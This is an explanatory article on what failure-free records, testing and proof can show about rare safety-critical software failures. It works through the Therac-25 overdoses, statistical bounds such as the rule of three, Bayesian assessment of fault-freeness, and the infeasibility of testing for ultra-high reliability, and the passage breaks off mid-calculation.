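# Evidence for claims that a rare software failure has never occurred

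## What is being claimed when a software failure is said never to have occurred?

Makers of safety-critical software (software that can injure people when it goes wrong) often state that some dangerous failure has never happened. Regulators repeat such statements, and developers of AI systems now make similar ones about their models. People rely on these statements when deciding whether to keep a hospital machine in service, approve a design, or look for another cause of a problem. But such a statement can mean that nobody has complained, that nothing has gone wrong so far, that the risk is very small, or that the design rules the failure out. Years without an accident may strongly support one of these claims but barely support another.

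### Faults, failures and exposure

A *fault* is a defect in the software, such as a wrong line of code. A *failure* is an event in which the running system does something it must not do, or does not do something it must. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an *error*, a wrong value or state inside the system, between the two. A fault lies dormant until some input or circumstance makes it produce an error, and many errors disappear before they affect anything outside the system. A program can therefore contain a fault for its whole working life and never fail.

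A *failure mode* is a defined kind of failure, such as delivering a radiation overdose. Every claim that a failure has "never" occurred depends on which mode the speaker has in mind, and the choice of mode can determine whether the claim is true. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that nobody has traced the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly, provided that its developers followed the main aviation software standard of 1992 or its successor. The paper adds that the flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 did implement its requirements, which called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. The software still failed under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because a system also fails when its specification describes the job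 wrongly.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred. Engineers count it in hours for a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, and in demands for one that acts only when called on, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For a car the unit may be miles, and for a chatbot, conversations. Running a machine in one mode adds no exposure to a fault in another mode, because that fault could not have caused a failure during that time.

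The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces the test cases with the same probabilities as in actual use. If the probabilities differ, hours of testing are poor evidence of how the system will behave in service. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) points out that reliability depends on the environment as well as the product, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another.

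### Why deterministic software needs probabilities

Software does not wear out, and a simple program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A program that has failed on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood accepts this but still treats failure as uncertain, because nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. He therefore disagrees with some engineers, who conclude that software is either right or wrong and that a failure rate for it makes no sense.

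*Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) compares this with throwing a die. Anyone who records the die's position, speed and spin as a robot hand releases it can calculate which face will land uppermost. For people who know only that speed and spin lie within certain ranges, the result is a matter of chance, and the odds depend on how much of those ranges leads to each face. Similarly, every possible input to a program can be marked 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it does not. These marks are not random, but when inputs arrive with the frequencies of real use, the expected share of zeros is a probability of failure.

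Timing can also be part of the trigger. Many programs run several tasks at once on shared data, and a *race condition* exists when the result depends on which task reaches the data first. Ladkin and colleagues list race conditions, clocks and stored data among the things that stop a real system from behaving deterministically.

The triggers can be very rare. Littlewood reprints figures that Adams compiled in 1984 from problem reports on nine IBM products. In each product, roughly a third of the faults were in the rarest class, in which a given fault would appear about once in 5,000 years of running. At most around one per cent were in the most troublesome class, in which a given fault would appear about once in 19 months. A customer with one copy would in practice never meet a given 5,000-year fault, but a vendor with ten thousand customers could expect to hear of it about twice a year.

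Daniels and Tudor object that the usual models treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of success every time. Their example is a program whose counter overflows on run 65,536. After 65,535 perfect runs an observer would be very confident, and the next run would fail. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run cleanly for 35,040 hours before failing. Littlewood had already conceded part of this on a mailing list in 2015, writing that the simple models suit many systems but plainly not others, so anyone who uses them must show that the conditions hold. In a reply to that message, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Jensen (2015) went further, arguing that software failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for ordinary probability to describe well. These objections make it harder to infer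 a failure rate from a clean record, but they do not remove the uncertainty about when a trigger will arrive, which is the reason for wanting a rate.

### Four claims

| Claim | What it covers | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No report: "We have received no report of this failure." | The speaker's own information, up to today | A search of complaints, lawsuits, service calls and internal messages across the whole organisation |
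| No occurrence: "This failure has not happened." | A finite past | A stated exposure, and grounds for thinking that someone would have noticed and recorded a failure |
| Bounded rate: "This failure happens less often than once in so many hours." | Future use under similar conditions | Enough exposure, in use or in tests that match the operational profile, and a stated level of confidence |
| Impossibility: "This failure cannot happen." | Every input and every timing, including those nobody has met yet | A proof that covers all cases, or a physical barrier that works whatever the software does |

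Readers can easily move from a weaker claim in this table to a stronger one without noticing. How well an absence of reports supports the claim that no failure occurred depends on the *search sensitivity*, the probability that a failure would have been found if it had occurred. A past without failures supports only a *rate bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at a given level of confidence. That bound is never zero, so no failure-free record, however long, can show that the failure is impossible.

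The rate of a failure can be below one in a million hours even if the failure has already happened once. A company can also have a report on file of a failure that never took place. One confirmed case refutes both "it has not happened" and "it cannot happen", but it may not refute a claim that the rate is below a given bound.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses, and some died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files.

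The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the area under treatment. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. The machine was dangerous if the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that block the beam unless everything is in place. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

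AECL's March 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure, and expressly excluded any remaining programming errors. Huff (2003), in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, explains that the analysts excluded these errors because they assumed the software's design was sound, as much of the code came from older Therac machines that had run for years without detectable errors.

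#### What AECL told Yakima, and what it knew

In December 1985 a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State developed a striped reddening on her hip after treatment. The staff ruled out chemotherapy and a heating pad as causes, and on 31 January 1986 they wrote to AECL. The company's technical support supervisor answered on 24 February that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error, and gave two pages of technical reasons. The supervisor added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients."

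The opening statement is a claim of impossibility. The added remark is a claim of no occurrence, softened by "apparently" until it is hardly more than a claim of no report. It was wrong on either reading. By that date, according to Leveson and Turner, AECL had dealt with the following:

- In June 1985, after a patient in Marietta, Georgia, suffered a radiation burn, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. Its engineers called back three days later and said no.
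- In July 1985 a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, reported an apparent radiation injury, and AECL sent an engineer. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is around 200.
- In November 1985 the Georgia patient sued. AECL's quality assurance manager later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the lawsuit reached the company only in March 1986. The physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, relying on Still, dated the official notice to November 1985, and so does an internal FDA memo.
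- In January 1986 the Hamilton clinic's attorney wrote about continuing trouble with the turntable, including four incidents, and asked for an independent device to check its position. Canada's radiation regulator had asked for one in November.

The supervisor may have written in good faith. Huff found no evidence that news of the Georgia case ever reached the people at AECL who answered other hospitals. If it never did, the supervisor was honestly reporting what one person knew, and the hospital mistook that for the machine's history. The omission of the Hamilton injury is harder to explain, since AECL had modified the Yakima machine because of it.

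AECL gave another assurance based on those modifications. Its engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction, but they suspected a microswitch that sensed the turntable's position. They redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL admitted to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. This is a claim about a rate, but it gives only the ratio between the old rate and the new one. Since the old rate was unknown, the new one was too. Leveson and Turner guess that someone multiplied the failure probability of the microswitch by those of the other interlocks, which would cover only one route to an overdose and leave out the software. They also think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose. Yakima's physicist later wrote that with such an improvement the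 staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction", and the hospital put the injury down to "cause unknown".

Leveson (2017), in the thirty-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, rejects such figures altogether. Leveson argues that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough to do so could fix it instead. This argument is persuasive for a specific flaw but has less force against a failure rate measured over a known amount of use. AECL had not offered such a rate.

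#### How a physicist reproduced the fault

The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had used its Therac-25 for two years, on more than 500 patients, without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986 the machine stopped during a treatment, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescription. Later simulations indicated that the real dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months after the treatment.

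Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, which was another claim of impossibility. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said that AECL staff also told him they knew of no overexposure accidents with the Therac-25. That was a claim that no accident had been reported, and AECL's dealings with Hamilton contradicted it. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second patient, who died within three weeks.

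The same operator had been at the keyboard both times, and she remembered exactly what she had typed. She and Hager kept trying until they got the message to appear. The overdose occurred when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator does, and Hager needed some practice before he could trigger it at will. The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error, and Hager had to explain how fast to type. AECL then measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the field.

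The sequence ran roughly like this (AECL's own description, on which Leveson and Turner had to rely, leaves some questions open):

1. The operator enters "x" for X-rays by mistake, completes the prescription and brings the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software registers that data entry is complete.
2. One routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
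3. Within those eight seconds the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons, and returns to the command line. The screen now shows the correct prescription.
4. Another routine, running at the same time, reads the corrected entry and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The routine that sets the magnets should keep checking for edits, but a programming mistake turns the check off after the first of several short delays. The correction comes too late for it. Treatment begins with beam settings for X-rays and the turntable in position for electrons.

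This is a race condition, and it shows how little of a machine's history may count as exposure to a fault. Most of the treatments at Tyler used X-rays. Only sessions in which somebody corrected the mode within the eight-second window tested this fault, and those presumably became more common as the operator typed faster. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". At best, such a figure could support a bound on the failure rate. It did not include a count of quick edits, so it could support almost no claim about this failure mode.

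#### The same fault in the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, heard about Tyler and tried to reproduce the error on his Therac-20 but at first could not. He then connected it with the fuses and breakers that tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started on the machine. The trouble would then disappear for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of their editing sequences set off the fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and the fault blew a fuse instead.

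Whether the fault had ever caused a failure on the Therac-20 depends on what counts as a failure. It had never caused an overdose, but it had been shutting down Chicago's machine in the middle of sessions for as long as the centre had owned it. The record of no overdoses was for the software and the interlocks together, and AECL had reused the software without the interlocks. Leveson and Turner draw the general rule that long use of software in one system does not make it safe in another.

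#### A second fault

On 17 January 1987 the Therac-25 at Yakima overdosed another patient because of a different fault. While the machine was getting ready, the software ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. Leveson and Turner report that the operator pressed "set" at such a moment, with the turntable still in the position for lining up the patient, where the beam should never come on. The counter was as regular as the one Daniels and Tudor imagined, but the timing of the operator's press was a matter of chance.

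Yakima's staff then reviewed the case of their December 1985 patient and concluded that she too had received an overdose. Her injury had been missing from the record for a year because AECL had declared an overdose impossible. During that year, AECL told Tyler that it knew of no such accidents. When people accept an assurance that a failure is impossible, they don't record cases of it, and the lack of recorded cases is then taken as evidence for the assurance.

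The FDA made a more careful claim. Ed Miller, one of its directors, observed in 1987 that these machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise instant. He wrote that the agency could not say with certainty that all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Those features included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Miller's confidence therefore depended on the kind of hardware safeguard that had protected patients in Chicago, not on the software being free of faults. Huff records no further accident reports from the refitted machines.

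## How much does a record with no failures prove?

The Therac-25 in Tyler treated more than 500 patients before its first known overdose. A record like this is strong evidence against a high failure rate but very weak evidence against a low one.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose every patient has the same chance p of an overdose, whatever happened to earlier patients. The chance that one patient avoids an overdose is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, the chance of a machine treating 500 patients without an overdose would be less than 1%, so Tyler's record was strong evidence against a rate that high. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 61%, so the record was almost no evidence against that rate.

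To state a bound, an engineer picks a confidence level C, usually 95% or 99%, and finds the value of p at which a clean record would have had a chance of only 1 − C. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives the bound:

p ≤ 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

For 500 patients and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. When n is large, the formula is very close to 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%, because the natural logarithms of 0.05 and 0.01 are about −3.0 and −4.6. Statisticians call 3/n the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule slightly overstates the bound for short records, giving 30% after 10 clean demands when the exact figure is 26%.

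The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which one would expect about three failures over the period of the record. A system with that rate still has about a 1 in 20 chance of having none. People who conclude from zero failures that the rate is zero are treating 0/500, the rate that best fits the record, as an upper limit. Doubling the length of a failure-free record only halves the bound.

Tyler's bound also depends on what counts as a demand. For the fault behind Malfunction 54, the only demands are quick corrections of the mode. If there had been 20 of them, all harmless, the bound on the chance of failure would have been 14% per correction.

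For a system that runs continuously, the unknown is the failure rate λ, in failures per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so after t failure-free hours the upper bound on λ is 3/t at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the failure-free hours needed to support such claims. To claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years on one machine or one year on 34 machines. Even if all of AECL's "2,700 hours of use" had been relevant and free of failures, they would have supported a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours.

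The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have come up less than one time in 20. To claim a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, one also has to say how plausible the various rates were before the record began. People often confuse the two, and Ladkin and Littlewood themselves explain the 95% as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the claim.

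### Starting from a prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, an observer does this with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance that this rate would have produced the record, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, the observer's belief after seeing the record.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this to an observer who knows almost nothing, and who treats every value of λ as equally plausible. The derivation takes three steps:

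1. After t₀ failure-free hours, the observer weights each λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that it would have produced this record. Rescaled, the posterior is t₀e^(−λt₀).
2. For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt).
3. Averaging that chance over the posterior gives t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so software must have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for another billion. After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 91% chance of lasting another 100, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

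With this flat prior, the posterior probability that λ lies below 3/t₀ is 95%, so the popular reading of the classical bound happens to be right in this case. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. They also tried a more common way of representing ignorance, but it gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures.

They then ask what a better-informed observer could conclude. In their example, the software must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failure. They looked for priors, within a standard family of distributions, that would let the observer accept the software after this test. One of the least demanding gave it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, and the test raised that to 50%. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the software meets the requirement must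 have been nearly as confident beforehand, and that earlier confidence needs other evidence to support it.

### When the software may have no fault

All these priors give zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so the predicted chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start instead with a probability P that the software is *fault-free*, meaning that it contains no fault that could cause a safety failure in the use they are assessing. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls much the same property "perfection" and holds that sufficiently simple software can have it, though nobody can be certain that it does.

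Fault-free software survives any number of demands, so the chance of survival never falls below P, the probability that the software is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will meet 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will cause no accident, an assessor could show that it fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that the software is fault-free gives at least the same assurance. This probability also transfers to a new site more easily than a failure rate does, because it depends only on which demands can arise, not on how often each one does.

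The other 10% still matters. If an aircraft's software had a 90% chance of being fault-free but would otherwise fail on one flight in a hundred, few people would want to fly in it. A clean record helps here, because it counts against the possibility of a fault that often causes failures. Let q be the chance of failure on each demand if the software does have a fault. After n clean demands, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

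[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the chance, judged from the start, that all n + m demands succeed, and the denominator is the chance that the first n do. However, nobody knows q.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

An expert could supply a full distribution for q, but Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that it would be very useful. People judge probabilities well in work such as weather forecasting, where they make many predictions and soon learn which were right. But an assessor of critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

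In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. They then search all the priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that leads to the least favourable prediction, given the record, and use that prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that if an assessor states only P, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value of q. Suppose that P is 50%, that the software has met 1,000 demands without failing, and that it will meet another 1,000:

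| Chance of failure per demand, if there is a fault | Chance that faulty software would have passed the first 1,000 | Probability of a fault after the clean record | Chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 27% | 83.0% |
| 1 in 1,135 | 41% | 29% | 82.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 48% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |

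A fault that often causes failures would almost certainly have caused one already. A fault that very rarely does so has probably caused none so far and will probably cause none in the next 1,000 demands. The worst case is a fault in between, just rare enough to have caused no failures so far. Even then, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 demands without a failure is 82.8%, and the assessor can claim that much without any opinion about q. An observer who began with the flat prior would have put the chance at about 50%.

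The result depends almost entirely on P and on the ratio of future use to past use. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system that has worked for a year across a fleet of cars. If P was 50%, the chance of another year without a failure is above 80%, and if P was 90%, it is above 95%. For longer predictions, the guaranteed chance falls back towards P. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini later developed this reasoning for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), where each period of safe operation on a limited scale justifies a somewhat larger one.

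A prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic prediction. In the same example, an assessor might assume that faulty software is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1, so that on average it would fail on half of all demands. A few successes largely rule out software that fails that often, and after 1,000 successes the predicted chance of another 1,000 is 99.95%. The difference between this and 82.8% comes entirely from an assumption about q for which the assessor had no evidence.

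Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure the same effect in the amount of testing required. They consider assessors who state how probable it is that the failure probability lies in each of several ranges, but nothing about where it lies within a range. An assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be free of failures. A second assessor, who gives the same probabilities as the first to three ranges (below one in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above), needs 46,861. The second needs about ten times as many because they assume nothing about how probability is spread within each range.

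Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst prior depends on the question. A prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands may give an optimistic answer to another question, such as how likely the software is to be fault-free, so an assessor can't reuse one worst case for every question.

#### After a failure

A single failure shows that the software was not fault-free, so the probability that it is fault-free drops to zero. If the assessor had stated nothing else, the worst remaining possibility is software that fails nearly always, and the guaranteed chance of future survival is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result. They argue that when a product with a reputation for being nearly immune to design faults fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and they can no longer use the old argument for its safety.

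After a failure, manufacturers usually repair the fault and start counting again. Littlewood and Wright argued in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, after one failure the assessor with the uniform prior needs 9,229 demands in total, about twice as many as before. The assessor who states only the three ranges needs 52,320.

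#### Where the probability of fault-freeness comes from

The calculation is only as reliable as P, and P is hard to justify. One way to estimate P is from the developer's history. If a development method has succeeded on all n projects so far, and an observer began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance of success on the next project as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But "success" here would have to mean that the earlier products were fault-free, and their owners know only that the products have not failed yet.

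Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a way round this. Long use of the earlier products without failure can justify the belief that their failure rates were zero or very close to it, and the difference matters little for predictions over a limited period. They concede that evidence about development methods is not widely available, and think that for now their approach suits organisations with good internal records. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that developers of safety-critical software expect neither to find faults after the final checks nor to see failures in service, so counting faults and failures cannot establish how well a development standard works. Rushby proposed experiments to test the link between standards and fault-freeness instead. According to Zhao, a very cautious result can also be used to warn a regulator how much of a more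 confident claim rests on assumption.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these figures, classical and Bayesian, come from a simple model. Statisticians call a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure a *Bernoulli process*, and its counterpart in continuous time a *Poisson process*. Ladkin and Littlewood set out what has to be true before anyone can treat software this way:

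- The outcome of one demand must not depend on earlier ones. A reactor protection system that resets itself completely after each demand can meet this condition. Software that keeps data in memory may still qualify if it resets regularly and the assessor counts everything between one reset and the next as a single demand.
- The operational profile must stay the same. Some programs have a maintenance mode that an unusual combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode they stop doing their normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its record, although the two sets of inputs are almost identical.
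- The software must stay the same. A repair can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they could see to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards.
- Someone must have detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked. In practice detection is rarely perfect, and each failure that people miss makes the bound look better than it is.

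If the first condition fails and the demands are not independent, the record can prove much less. Suppose 3,000 clean demands came in batches of 100 nearly identical ones, so that each batch would pass or fail as a whole. The record then contains 30 independent trials, and the bound at 95% confidence is about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include an assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. They applied this to a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software whose failures cluster can be very likely to pass a long test even if its overall chance of failure is unacceptably high.

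The second condition requires the assessor to know what the software's inputs are, which a record can't show. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS, the satellite navigation system. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) describes a similar trial in the North Sea, where jamming GPS disabled a ship's radar. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS signals. Years of good service with GPS available would have been no evidence about service without it.

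Ladkin and Littlewood apply the conditions to a common request. A client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function, and would like to put this number into the formula. But the only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system received during the run, including the timing. Such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the formula holds only if the same sequences occur in future use, and they cannot see how anyone would show that. This seems too strict. The past and future sequences need only come from the same distribution, just as an opinion poll can represent a population without interviewing anyone twice. The client would still have to show that they do, and logs from other people's products are not enough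 to show it.

### The dispute over using such numbers

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that leaving software out of risk calculations can misdirect safety work. In one example, an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a second mechanical part fails. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100, and the second part with probability 1 in 100,000. Analysts often assign software an absurdly small failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the second part account for almost all the risk. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the chance that the program and its backup both fail is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from the second part, so engineers should start with the program and its backup. An estimate of the program's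 failure probability to the right order of magnitude is enough to reach this conclusion.

Daniels and Tudor think that such figures do more harm than good. They accept the assumption of a fixed chance of success on each run for something like a simple interlock with no memory, but not for most programs, citing examples such as the overflowing counter and the leap-year fault. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, though the formula gives the same result for both.

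Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that assessing date-dependent software without sampling the dates on which it will run is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistics. They defend the simple model for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. Other models relax the assumptions for systems that don't meet them. Ladkin argues that the model never applied to the example of a run that inherits a counter from the previous run, because such a run is not an independent trial, and that in the leap-year example a clean record gives no confidence about the future dates, because they all lie outside the observed profile. Ladkin also sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies.

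These replies defend the mathematics, but much of the practical objection remains. An assessor who doesn't know about the counter or the date can't tell from the record whether the model applies. Ladkin's answer about the million copies works only if every trial starts from a reset. A fault that needs two hours of continuous running will never appear in one-hour runs, however many there are. Ladkin and Littlewood had themselves heard from assessors that a sizeable number of developers simply want to "put in the numbers", and knew of very few cases where anyone had adequately demonstrated the reliability of the software behind a safety function.

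Two of the critics, Daniels and Tudor, base their case for the aviation software standard on its safety record over nearly 30 years of service. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is itself a statistical argument, made without stating the exposure or the strength of the conclusion. They agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive. But using the record of past aircraft to justify high confidence in a new system before it enters service requires an estimate of how often the standard's methods produce the required result.

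Refusing to use service records also has a drawback, because it can mean replacing software that has a long record with new software that has none. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have gone decades without a failure caused by software. Its engineers wrote the software before the current industrial safety standard existed, so under that standard the company would have to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new application.

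Statistical testing has worked best where the claim was modest. The main computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000, because a separate hard-wired system stood behind it. Littlewood and Strigini report that testing eventually demonstrated this level of reliability with high confidence. By the simple formula, supporting such a claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure.

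Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that people credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could prove anything. They had set no such limit, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers have made long simulated tests affordable, and as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and detects wrong answers. Ashmore's automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on one processor core. At that speed, it would take four hours to run the 4.61 million tests needed to claim less than one failure in a million demands at 99% confidence. For software that runs continuously, claiming less than one failure in a million hours at the same confidence needs 4.61 million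 hours of testing, or about 526 years on a single machine.

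## Can testing or proof rule out the rarest failures?

A rate of one failure in a million hours is already too low to demonstrate on a single machine. The target for software that can bring down an airliner is a thousand times lower, at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and Littlewood mentions a figure of 10⁻¹² for some railway applications. Engineers who state such a rate before a system enters service cannot have observed it, so they must have inferred it from something else.

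### The test time for one failure in a billion hours

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the main ways to quantify the reliability of such software. They call a system *ultrareliable* if it fails less than once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

Butler and Finelli begin with life testing, in which engineers run several copies of a system under real conditions until one fails. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and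 that a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate anyway.

A test that ends without a failure is somewhat cheaper. By the formula for clean records, a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence needs 4.6 billion failure-free hours:

| Claimed failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on ten test rigs running day and night | Time for 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each |
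|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 526 years | 1.5 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 460 million | 5,260 years | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 52,600 years | 150 years |

A fleet can accumulate the hours, but only with passengers on board. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet in the table would have about three failures a year. The fleet would also have to fly the same software for 150 years to support the strictest claim, because every change to the software starts a new record.

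Testing faster than real time helps systems that receive few inputs much more than those that receive many. Butler and Finelli suppose that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives one input a day could then meet their flight requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. Flight control receives ten or more inputs a second, each of them another chance to fail, and would still need 1.14 million years.

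Cheaper computing has reduced the time this testing would take since 1993. If 10,000 processor cores each simulated flight at 100 times real time, they would complete 4.6 billion hours in about 190 days. But the simulations would not include any condition that the simulator's designers had never thought of.

### Extrapolating from repairs

A *reliability growth model* makes use of the failures that turn up during testing. Engineers repair the program after each failure, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie fairly close to a straight line. The calculation then goes as follows:

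1. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 inputs. For a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during the flight, the program may fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs.
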